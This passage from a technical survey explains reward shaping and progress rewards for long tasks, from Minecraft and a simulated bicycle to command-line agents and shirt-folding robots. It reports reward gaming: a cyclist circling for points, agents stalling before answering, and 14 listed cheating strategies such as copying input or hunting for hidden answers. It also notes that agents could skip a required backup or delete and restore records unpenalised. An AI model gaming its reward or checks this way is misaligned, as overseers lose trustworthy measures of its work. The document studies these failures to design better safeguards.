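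The researchers labelled the recordings with 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, each with its own reward for completion. During testing, the agent followed a fixed list of tasks, beginning with ten logs and ending with the diamond. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 hour-long attempts in which three versions obtained each item. All three use the same kind of world model.

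| Item | Cloning without tasks | Cloning with the list of tasks | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The players in the recordings had followed the recipes, but an agent trained to imitate them without task labels almost never made an iron pickaxe. Adding task labels in training and giving the agent a designer's list of tasks in testing raised the rate from 0.1% to 16.9%. Reinforcement learning helped most with the late items and made little difference to the early ones, which the agent already obtained nearly every time.

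These diamond rates aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because the conditions were so different. Align-RUDDER and DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, while the other two had to drag objects around a menu with the mouse.

| System | Practice in the game | Time per attempt | Attempts with a diamond | Source of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-RUDDER | At most 8 million steps, about 110 hours | 15 minutes | 0.1% | Demonstrations |
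| Video PreTraining | 194,000 hours | 10 minutes | Almost 20% | Designers |
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours | Up to 30 minutes | 0.4% | The game |
| Dreamer 4 | None | 60 minutes | 0.7% | Designers |

Video PreTraining's much higher rate came with about 140 times as much practice as DreamerV3, as well as the web videos.

### Agents that already know the recipes

Some researchers still train controllers for this task and score them by milestones, as in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026). The agents that get furthest in 2026, however, are general-purpose language models that write programs to control the player and receive no rewards in Minecraft.

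In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, without giving them a curriculum or list of steps. The team had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The agents knew the order of steps from their training data, which contains a lot about Minecraft. This was a single run on the Easy setting, and the software connecting the programs to the game reported blocks hidden behind solid rock, which a human player can't see.

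Knowing where hidden blocks are is a large advantage. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same language models with and without this knowledge, for one hour of game time per attempt. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of attempts when their tools could locate buried ore, but in only 32% to 40% when the tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched. The strongest model they tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of attempts with the same restriction.

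Yi and colleagues also split the chain into stages and started one mid-sized model at each stage with the prerequisites already in hand. When its tools did not reveal hidden blocks, the model completed 148 of 150 attempts at stages with nothing hidden to find, such as crafting from materials on the surface. At stages that required finding iron, diamonds or other hidden targets, it completed 41 of 150, compared with 125 when the tools could locate them. The instructions already specified how deep to dig and in what pattern, so the model's difficulty was in finding the ore rather than in choosing the next step. At the diamond stage, human operators with the same tools and limited view found a diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for the model.

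## A simulated bicycle and command-line agents, paid for progress

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earned a point only the first time it obtained each item. Such a rule is harder to write for a journey than for a list of items, because an agent can approach its destination, turn away and approach again. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained a simulated cyclist to stay upright and ride to a goal.

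In their first experiments, the cyclist earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Suppose the goal is a kilometre away and the cyclist earns one point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer during half of each lap and loses that ground during the other half, so it earns 60 points a lap. After 17 laps, or about 3.2 kilometres, it has more points than it would have earned by riding straight to the goal. Riding straight earns about three times as much per metre, but only until the cyclist reaches the goal, and circling can continue indefinitely.

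### Taking the reward back

If the cyclist also lost a point for every metre it moved away, each lap would add up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule and traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that break it. The designer gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number called its potential, written Φ. For the cyclist, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Each step then earns an extra reward of

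γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the same sum for a rollout of *N* steps:

return with shaping = original return + γ^*N* × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

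If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes the return of every rollout from the same start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A loop in the middle of a rollout doesn't change the total shaping reward, but it may delay the original reward.

A drawer task with three states shows how this works: the drawer is closed and empty, the drawer is open, or the task is finished, with the object inside the closed drawer. Finishing earns one point and ends the rollout. From the open state, the robot can either finish or shut the drawer empty. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the states have potentials of 0, 0.5 and 0, in that order, opening the drawer earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Shutting it empty earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and finishing earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table compares this with a simple bonus of 0.45 for opening the drawer and no penalty for shutting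 it.

| Rollout | Original return | With a simple bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, finish | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Open, shut, open, finish | 0.73 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| Open and shut for ever | 0 | 2.37 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the best policy is to open and shut the drawer forever. Potential-based shaping leaves the original returns unchanged, because the first state's potential is zero, but still gives the robot useful information earlier. The robot receives 0.45 as soon as it opens the drawer, even if it has never finished the task, and the last step's reward is smaller to offset this.

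### When the guarantee holds

Shaping can teach an agent the wrong choice if final states have nonzero potentials. In an example from Grześ, an agent in a state with a potential of zero chooses between two exits. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first exit and 109 for the second, so the agent learns to take the first. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

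Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the extra reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the exits can have different potentials too. The final state also needs a potential of zero when a rollout stops because time has run out, even though the same state keeps its ordinary potential in rollouts that continue past it.

The guarantee concerns which policy is best, but an agent with limited practice may not find that policy. A misleading potential can make the agent explore the wrong places for a long time. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. A particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular task.

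This kind of shaping doesn't help GRPO, and neither would RUDDER's redistributed rewards. Without discounting and with a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every rollout from the same start.

### Potentials from demonstrations

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the three-state drawer, these values are 0.9 when the drawer is closed and 1 when it is open. Opening the drawer and finishing the task then each earn a shaped reward of zero, while shutting the drawer empty earns −0.19, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly. Designers don't know these values in advance, but a demonstration gives some information about which states and actions lead to success.

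Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential from the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrator's. They gave the potential to a state and an action together, relying on an extension of the 1999 proof. For a given state and action, their program looks up every point in the demonstrations where the demonstrator took the same action. It scores each one as

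similarity = exp(−*d*² / 2σ)

where *d* is the distance between the two states after every variable has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and σ sets how far the influence of a demonstration reaches. The highest similarity becomes the potential. An exact match scores 1. With their setting of σ = 0.2, a state that differs by half the range of one variable scores 0.54. If the demonstrator never took that action, the potential is zero.

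They tested this on a standard problem in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. With one demonstration of 128 steps, the agent learned much faster than with the original reward alone. It needed far shorter demonstrations than two comparison methods to learn good policies, sometimes as few as two steps. With the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, the comparison methods did better. About 5% of the demonstrator's moves were random, and the comparison methods averaged these out, while the potential rewarded them like any other move. In a version of the game *Super Mario Bros.*, a single run by a poor player also sped up learning.

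The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shaping rewards, because Brys and colleagues also used the potential as the agent's starting estimate of each action's value. The agent therefore favoured the demonstrated actions from its first attempt.

Demonstrations can conflict, because two people may act differently in the same state. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore fitted one simple reward function to all the demonstrations together and used it as the potential. On its first attempt at a maze, the agent did much worse with this potential than without it, averaging −7,973 points against −3,730. The agent with the potential then learned so much faster that its total loss over all of training was 38% smaller. The two agents' final performances didn't differ significantly, as the 1999 theorem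 would lead one to expect once both had learned the maze well.

### Away from the demonstrated path

Brys and colleagues compare their potential to a landscape with mountain ranges along the demonstrations and flat plains everywhere else. An agent that leaves a range loses potential and regains it by returning. On the plains, the potential is the same everywhere, so it gives the agent no guidance. If the robot knocks the object onto the floor, which the demonstrator never did, it has to rely on the original reward, which may be hundreds of steps away. Every demonstrated step also has the same potential of 1, so the agent can't tell from the potential how far along the demonstration it is.

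Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*. They gave each demonstrated state a value that rises towards the end of the demonstration. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is about 0.37 at 100 steps from the goal and 0.90 at ten steps. For states off the path, they first trained a network on earlier experience from other tasks to estimate how easily the agent can move between nearby states. To find a state's potential, the method adds the ease of reaching each demonstrated state to that demonstrated state's value, and takes the highest sum. Moving to states of higher potential therefore takes the agent back to the demonstration and then along it.

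Earlier methods, including that of Brys and colleagues, used hand-designed distances. A gripper just above a closed drawer is only centimetres from the object inside, but many steps from being able to grasp it. A distance estimate learned from experience can reflect this, but it is reliable only over short distances. In one experiment, where a robot pushed a puck across a table, the network learned about pushes of up to 10 centimetres. States too far from every demonstration have zero potential, so the shaping reward still gives the agent no guidance there, although this region now starts farther from the demonstrated path.

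Koprulu and colleagues also deliberately broke the guarantee for part of the training. They started the agent with a discount factor of zero but still calculated the potential with the original factor. The agent therefore optimized only its next reward, and moved toward states with higher potential. They then raised its discount factor in stages to the original value, where the 1999 result applied again.

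### Why paying the score itself rewards stalling

A designer who has a progress score could also give the score as a reward at every step. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (November 2026) proved that this can't be neutral over loops. Their agents answer questions about a series of images, using tools that read text or measure objects. Each image disappears when the next one arrives, so the agent has to store notes and look them up later. A program checks which subgoals the agent has completed with proper evidence, and the score is the fraction of all subgoals completed this way.

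Suppose the reward for a step depends only on the score before and the score after it. Call it *F*(before, after). It is neutral over loops if the rewards add up to zero whenever the score returns to where it started. The proof needs three loops:

- Staying at 0 is a loop, so *F*(0, 0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to *x* and back is a loop, so the reward for the way back is minus the reward for the way up. Let *h*(*x*) stand for *F*(0, *x*). Then *F*(*x*, 0) = −*h*(*x*).
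- Going from 0 to *x*, then to *y*, then back to 0 is a loop, so *h*(*x*) + *F*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*y*) = 0.

The last line gives *F*(*x*, *y*) = *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*), so the reward has to be a difference between two values of the same function. This theorem has no discounting and does not cover the best policy, which a loop-neutral reward can still change because the final score stays in the total.

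Chen and colleagues then compare two imaginary agents. One completes every subgoal except the answer in its first step, then does nothing. The other makes steady progress and answers correctly in the last step. In a 30-step task with ten equal subgoals, if each step earns the current score, the stalling agent collects 30 × 0.9 = 27 points and the finishing agent collects 15.5. If each step earns the change in score, they collect 0.9 and 1. The stalling agent is unrealistically quick, but a slower one would have much the same incentive to stall when each step earns the current score. Once its score reaches 0.9, answering adds only 0.1 to each remaining step, and if answering ends the rollout, the agent loses everything it could have earned by waiting.

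Rewarding changes in the score is also less sensitive to scoring mistakes. If each of the checker's scores is wrong by up to 0.1, the sum of the changes over a rollout is wrong by at most 0.2, however long the rollout lasts. Summing the scores over 30 steps could produce an error of 3.

Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model completed every subgoal with valid evidence and answered correctly.

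| Reward for progress | 500 test tasks | 200 further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself, at every step | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| None | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| The change in score, ignoring prerequisites | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| The change in score, with prerequisites | 25.8 | 15.5 |

The model did slightly worse when it earned the score at every step than when it earned nothing for progress. The 3.2-point difference between the first and last rows on the larger test is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.6-point difference that the prerequisites made is much less certain, since it amounts to only three of the 500 tasks.

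A seven-billion-parameter model trained with progress rewards reached strict completion on 60.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 53.5% when the same update method used a reward for the final answer alone. This measure somewhat favours progress rewards, because it counts the same subgoals they reward.

### Command-line tasks built from a hidden solution

A progress reward depends on how well its score measures progress. Designers usually have to learn that score from recordings when training a robot, but they can sometimes calculate it for work on a computer. *Tev*, by Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, describes 1,170 tasks that a language model carries out by typing commands. The researchers built each task backwards from its solution, and every stage has a known correct state.

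In one task, the agent must turn six months of messy sales data from a retail business into a clean database. A program first generates the true records of customers, products and transactions, and writes them to clean files. It then damages the files according to a recorded plan, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent is given only the damaged files and the instructions. Because the program has a record of all the damage, it can produce the correct database without solving the task, along with the correct contents of each intermediate table.

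The damage can be subtle. In another task, the agent reconstructs the accounts of an invented company. The company's cash for one year appears five times with four different values: 239, 243, 246 and 230 million dollars. The original annual report and an amendment to it are both wrong, and the figure of 230 is for a quarter. To reach the correct figure of 246, the agent has to apply a written policy about which source takes precedence.

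Changing the random seed produces a new set of records and errors, so the researchers can generate many versions of a task without paying a person to write or grade them. Coding agents wrote the generator programs, and the researchers reviewed each specification.

### Credit that depends on the prerequisites

After each turn, a scoring program compares the agent's files with the hidden solution and scores each part of the task between 0 and 1. In the sales task, the parts include the tables of customers and products, the table of transactions, the links between them, and the totals. Each part has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

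Each part counts at the lowest score among itself and all its direct and indirect prerequisites. The potential is the weighted sum of these scores.

Take four parts with equal weights, and invented scores. The links need both tables, and the totals need the links.

| Part | Its own score | Score that counts | If the transactions rise to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
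| Transactions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Links between tables | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Totals | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Potential | 0.825 | 0.55 | 0.925 |

Perfect totals add little to the potential while the transactions are mostly wrong, so an agent gains little by guessing or copying the totals. The rule also gives more credit for fixing the weak prerequisite, because the steps that depend on it then count for more. Improving the transactions from 0.4 to 0.9 raises the potential by 0.375, compared with 0.125 without the rule.

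### A deliberate departure from the 1999 theorem

Each turn earns a quarter of the change in potential. The untouched files have a potential of zero, so these rewards add up to a quarter of the final potential. The total for a rollout is

1 if the agent submits a correct solution + 0.25 × Φ(final files)

The 1999 conditions would require a final potential of zero. Hu and colleagues kept the final potential because without it, GRPO would again get no signal from groups in which every rollout fails.

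To see how much difference this makes on the sales task, they ran 24 groups of eight rollouts, half with the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half with the trained one. None of the 192 rollouts earned the point for a correct submission, so without the potential all 24 groups would have been useless. With it, the totals varied within every group. In one group, two agents submitted incomplete databases and five ran out of room for text. The eighth built a complete database but never submitted it, and earned 0.25.

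A correct submission always earns 1.25 and a failure never more than 0.25, so partial progress never earns a rollout more than a correct solution would. But average reward can still rank a less successful policy higher. Suppose one policy succeeds in 10% of rollouts and gets 90% of the way in the others, while a second succeeds in 25% and makes no progress in the rest. The first earns 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33 on average, and the second 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31. Training would favour the first, although it succeeds less than half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, which is still a wide margin for an agent whose success rate starts near zero.

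In groups without a success, the 0.25 weight on the progress score gives less protection against errors in that score than it seems to. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight and makes progress the whole objective. Hu and colleagues used 0.25 in every run and didn't tune it.

### Safeguards against false progress

To make it harder for agents to earn credit for progress without doing the work, Hu and colleagues admitted a task only if it passed automatic checks. They tried 14 kinds of cheating on each task, such as submitting empty files, copying the input, producing output in the right format with no content, or looking for the hidden answer. Each attempt had to score zero for both progress and the final result.

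Other checks test whether the score measures the right thing:

- Damaging the cause of each part of the reward must lower that part.
- The potential must rise to 1 along a reference solution and fall when something destroys completed work.
- Two solvers, written independently, must produce identical files. If they disagree, the instructions are ambiguous and the task is rejected.
- The progress score, the final check and the solvers must share no code, so that a bug in one doesn't carry over to the others.

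The researchers also keep the grading programs out of the agent's files. These precautions go well beyond testing only the final result. But the 14 kinds of cheating are only those the researchers thought of, and a model makes thousands of attempts in training, which give it many chances to find another.

### What the progress reward added

Hu and colleagues compared their reward directly with a reward for correct submissions alone, but only for a nine-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 18 long, expert-written tasks in computing and mathematics, with five attempts at each. The score is the average grade, including partial credit.

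| Training | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Correct submission only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| With the potential itself at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| With changes in potential | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

Rewarding only correct submissions brought no improvement, and each step took nearly twice as much computing, probably because the system discards groups without a signal and has to run new ones. With the progress reward, the average score rose by 0.04 and the agent solved one more task, but the evidence is weak because each version was trained only once. When Hu and colleagues kept the progress reward but compared each turn with the average of whole rollouts, rather than with the same turn in other rollouts, the gain of one solved task disappeared.

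The agents rewarded with the potential itself at every turn reached the same average score, but they worked longer and more often ran out of room before submitting. One would expect this kind of stalling from Chen and colleagues' theorem. This version also gave earlier turns no credit for later progress, so the stalling may have had more than one cause.

The larger models improved, but the researchers compared them only with their untrained versions. The 27-billion-parameter model solved five of the 18 tasks at least once after training, up from three. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a separate set of command-line tasks, its success rate on the computing and mathematics tasks rose from 4% to 10%. The best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5, scored 52%. These gains come from the new tasks and the new reward together. Hu and colleagues write that the progress reward has a bigger advantage at this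 size but give no figures.

A 320-billion-parameter model improved from 29% to 37% on the same set. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%, so training mainly made it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve.

### Progress without a check on the route

Apart from the act of submitting, the total reward depends only on the final files, not on which commands the agent typed or in what order. This is useful when there are many good ways to do the work, because the agent doesn't have to follow the route the designer had in mind.

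The prerequisites are therefore conditions on the files, not on the order of the agent's actions. An agent can calculate the totals before repairing the transactions and still get full credit for both once the transactions are right. If a company requires a backup before anyone changes a database, an agent that skips the backup but repairs the database correctly still earns 1.25, unless the backup is one of the files the program checks.

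Making rewards cancel over a loop has the same consequence. It stops the cyclist from gaining by riding away and coming back, but it also means that an agent that deletes a customer's records and later restores them loses nothing overall. Chen and colleagues' checker partly addresses this, because it counts a stored note only if the note cites the tool call that produced it.

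## Shirt folding and furniture assembly with a reward learned for each stage

A program could score the command-line agents by comparing their files with a hidden solution. A shirt-folding robot produces only camera images and joint positions, so designers usually train a network on recorded demonstrations to score its progress. Most methods divide the recordings into stages and train the network to recognise the current stage and estimate how much of it the robot has completed.

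### Why the finished result is a poor guide

The simplest learned reward is a goal detector, a network that tells finished situations from all others. In the drawer task, it scores an untouched drawer, an open drawer and an object on the floor all near zero because all three are unfinished, so early in training it is little better than a late-only reward. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) tested such a detector on three families of simulated tasks: moving objects, turning taps and opening cabinet doors. Even with unlimited checks for true success, no robot trained with it ever succeeded.

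Another approach rewards the robot for making the scene look more like a picture of the finished task. This can be misleading with a shirt. A crumpled shirt covers about as much of the table as a folded one, so flattening it may make the scene look less like the goal.

*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its stage-based reward, STDR, with two similarity rewards, VIP and LIV. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on three simulated tasks with a cube.

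| Reward | Pull the cube | Push the cube | Pick up the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| VIP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIV | 5.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| STDR | 95.9 | 94.3 | 63.2 |
| Written by hand | 95.5 | 93.1 | 96.1 |

The similarity rewards failed even on these short tasks. Part of the gap may come from the training data, because VIP learned from videos of people, while STDR learned from 30 demonstrations of each task. STDR also did better than both similarity rewards on the other 11 tasks in the study.

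STDR builds its reward from demonstration videos, which a vision-language model (one that processes images and text together) divides into stages. Smaller networks then learn from the stage labels to recognise the current stage and estimate progress within it. A robot that has finished *k* of a task's *K* stages and a fraction *p* of the next earns a reward of (*k* + *p*)/*K* at that step, and success earns 1.

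### Stages that several demonstrations share

Before such models existed, designers could look for stage boundaries in the movements themselves. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, did this with simulated parallel parking, where a car pulls up beside the space and then backs in. They used five demonstrations:

1. The program describes each short stretch of a demonstration with a simple linear rule and marks the moments when the rule changes.
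2. It groups changes that happen at similar places and times across the demonstrations. Each group becomes a subgoal.
3. It fits a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores highly, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the car's situation and on the subgoals it has already reached.

The program records those subgoals as a row of zeros and ones. An entry can change to one only if the entry before it is already one. In a simpler test, an agent had to visit one goal and then go back through a narrow passage to another. The correct direction in the passage depended on whether the agent had visited the first goal, which couldn't be determined from its position.

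After 1,250 attempts, the car parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline without stages. When Krishnan and colleagues removed speed from the car's inputs, the success rates after 2,000 attempts were 86% with stages and under 10% without. Stages helped most when the parking space was tight.

They also built a maze where adding stages made learning 60% slower. Only one path leads to the exit, and a reward fitted to the undivided demonstrations already marks that path.

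### Paying more for every later stage

Mu and colleagues assume that the designer can write a simple check for each stage. For the cabinet door, one check is whether the robot has grasped the handle and another is whether the door is open far enough. They then fill the gaps between stages with a learned score. In stage *k*, the reward is

*k* + ⅓ × tanh(score for stage *k*)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the reward per step is between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. The next stage always gives a higher reward, even if the network's estimate of progress within a stage is badly wrong.

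A separate classifier scores each stage. It learns to distinguish rollouts that got past the stage from those that didn't, and the designer can add demonstrations to the successful group. Many imitation methods instead train a classifier to tell the demonstrator from the robot. As the robot improves, the two become impossible to tell apart, and that classifier gives both a score of one half. The stage classifiers can still distinguish success from failure, so a new robot can learn from the finished reward.

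Mu and colleagues learned a reward from 74 objects and reused it to train policies for moving 1,600 others. This reward and the one they learned for taps each worked about as well as the benchmark's hand-written reward for the same task. The hand-written reward for cabinet doors took over 100 lines of code. When the researchers treated moving an object as two stages instead of three, training was slower but still worked, and with only one stage it failed.

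DrS and STDR both use the score itself as the reward at every step, as did the reward that made the image-reading agents stall. If success ends the rollout, a robot has the same incentive to wait just short of it. If the rollout continues after success, the finished state gives the highest reward at each remaining step, so the robot has no reason to wait.

*Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extended DrS in a system called DEMO3, which learns the stage reward, the policy and a world model together from camera images. The researchers tested it on 16 simulated tasks with sparse rewards. Seven tasks had only five demonstrations each, and the others had between five and 100. DEMO3 used its practice data 40% more efficiently than earlier methods on average, and 70% more on the hardest tasks.

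The learned reward accounts for only part of that gain. On five of the tasks, cloning the demonstrations first and replaying them throughout training already brought a large improvement. The learned reward mattered most on long tasks and when there were few demonstrations. *ERA* (2025) trained models to plan household tasks and to control a robot arm, and similarly found that dense rewards helped more on the long planning tasks than on the short control tasks.

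### Attaching a leg to a piece of furniture

Code can check whether a gripper holds a handle in a simulator, but a real robot needs an added sensor or a person watching. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, a method that infers the stage from video. Each stage has a short written description, and its network picks the description that best matches the last few frames.

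The network's reward has to agree with the stage number in the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues measured agreement in a way that ignores differences due to potential-based shaping, because such shaping can't change the best policy. Another training term made later frames of a demonstration score higher than earlier ones.

A reward model trained only on successes can misjudge failures, so they also trained it on the robot's own attempts. If the match between the video and the description fell below the lowest level seen in successful demonstrations, the program marked the stage as failed. It then assigned the rest of the attempt to that stage, regardless of how the later frames looked.

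In the real furniture task, the robot has to pick up a leg, insert it in a hole and screw it tight. The researchers used 300 demonstrations with stage labels, plus 200 attempts by an earlier policy to improve the reward model. The robot first learned from the recordings and then practised for 150 attempts.

| Reward | Subtasks completed before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, based on how well a model predicts the video | 1.10 | 1.25 |
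| DrS, with a person identifying the stages | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| REDS | 1.10 | 2.45 |

These figures are the average number of subtasks completed over 20 attempts, not the number of finished assemblies. An earlier policy that learned from 500 demonstrations and a sparse reward, without further practice, completed 1.8 subtasks. REDS had difficulty detecting small changes such as the turning of the screw, so its reward gave less guidance at the end of the task than at the beginning.

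### How far along is a half-folded shirt?

Designers often label demonstrations by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a recording counts as 50% progress. This works when all recordings proceed at a similar pace, but the time needed to flatten a shirt varies because it may land almost flat or in a tight ball.

Suppose two people each take 10 seconds to fetch a shirt, 60 to fold it and 10 to put it away, but before folding, one takes 10 seconds to flatten it and the other takes 90. If progress is labeled by elapsed time, the same flat shirt counts as 22% progress in the first recording and 59% in the second. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that such labels could range from 20% to 80% for identical situations, so a network trained on them gets contradictory labels for the same image.

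SARM replaces these labels with stages described in plain language, such as "flatten the T-shirt out". Annotators watch each video and mark where every stage starts and ends. The program averages the share of time that each stage takes across all recordings and labels each frame with

progress = average shares of the finished stages + average share of this stage × fraction of this stage elapsed

In one set of 500 recordings, fetching the shirt from the pile took 5% of the time on average, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A shirt that has just become flat therefore always counts as 35% progress, and one halfway through folding as 35% + 0.5 × 55% = 62.5%. Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time, so it keeps rising even while someone fumbles with a sleeve for ten seconds.

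The reward model predicts both the stage and the progress within it from the first frame of the attempt and eight recent frames, one second apart. One part of the network gives each stage a probability, and another estimates how much of the most likely stage is complete. The formula above then combines the stage and this estimate into one score.

Human demonstrations nearly always show progress increasing, so a model trained on them may never learn that progress can fall. Chen and colleagues therefore added reversed frames to the ends of some training sequences, a technique from the earlier model ReWiND. With this change, SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 attempts by a real robot, which were divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. Without the reversed frames it sorted 30 correctly, although its error on human demonstrations was about the same. A reward model that is accurate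 on demonstrations can therefore still misjudge attempts by the robot it is meant to train.

In one failed attempt, the robot almost finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND gave the final scene a high score, while SARM's score fell.

### Copying the useful parts of 200 hours

Chen and colleagues used the progress score mainly to decide which demonstrated movements a policy should copy, not to reward the robot during its own practice. Their method, reward-aligned behaviour cloning, measures how much the score changes over each stretch of 25 actions, which lasts just under a second.

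If the score falls, the stretch gets a weight of 0 and the policy doesn't learn from it. If the score rises by more than 0.01, the weight is 1. At that pace the whole task would take about 90 seconds, which only the fastest 5% of demonstrations achieved. Smaller gains get a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how they compare with the average change. For example, if the average is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.002, a gain of 0.003 gets a weight of 0.25.

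The researchers had 200 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations of uneven quality. They started every policy from the same pretrained robot model and trained it in one of four ways. The table shows successes in 12 trials of each task.

| Training | Pick up the shirt | Fold a flat shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all 200 hours | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloning the 20 hours of demonstrations under two minutes | 12 | 7 | 0 |
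| Weighted cloning with ReWiND's scores | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Weighted cloning with SARM's scores | 12 | 10 | 8 |

SARM succeeded on 83% of flat shirts and 67% of crumpled ones, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning of all the demonstrations. Cloning only the short demonstrations is a fairer comparison. SARM's lead of 10 successes to 7 on flat shirts could easily be chance, but its lead of 8 to 0 on crumpled shirts is very unlikely to be. Keeping only short demonstrations probably removes many of those with hard-to-flatten shirts, which are the examples the robot needs.

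With ReWiND, the weighting rule was the same, but the robot folded three crumpled shirts in 12 trials instead of eight. This suggests that the quality of the score matters too, though 12 trials each are too few to be certain.

Plain cloning was already perfect at picking up the shirt, which takes about five seconds, so all of the improvement came in the later stages.

### Dropped screws and second attempts

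Setbacks are common in longer tasks. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on tasks such as assembling a model aeroplane in nine stages, which takes three to five minutes. If the robot drops a screw, it loses its progress on that screw, but the wing it attached earlier is still in place.

Annotators mark the stage boundaries and any stretches where the work is poor or fails. Progress rises more slowly during poor work, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle. A failure, such as dropping the screw, resets progress on the current stage to zero. Each stage counts equally toward total progress, so after six of nine stages and half of the seventh, the total is 6.5/9, or 72%. If the screw falls at that point, the total drops to 6/9, or 67%, and rises again during the next attempt.

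Marking a minute of video this way took 1.5 minutes on average, compared with 2.6 minutes when annotators gave numerical progress scores directly. Reviewers accepted 90% of these labels without changes, compared with 76% of the numerical scores.

The rule assumes that finished stages stay finished. This assumption holds better for an attached wing than for a shirt, because one bad movement can undo both the shirt's folding and its flattening.

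SARM needs a new stage classifier for each task. Its successor, SARM2, covers several tasks with a fixed vocabulary of actions, so someone has to translate new stages into that vocabulary. Grana takes written descriptions of the stages as input, which let Cao and colleagues train it on 200 mostly short tasks before adapting it to long ones. The table compares the three after each learned from 15 labelled recordings per task. An error of 1 means the estimate is typically off by one stage.

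| Task | Stages | SARM | SARM2 | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Fire engine | 9 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Aeroplane | 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Red car | 10 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
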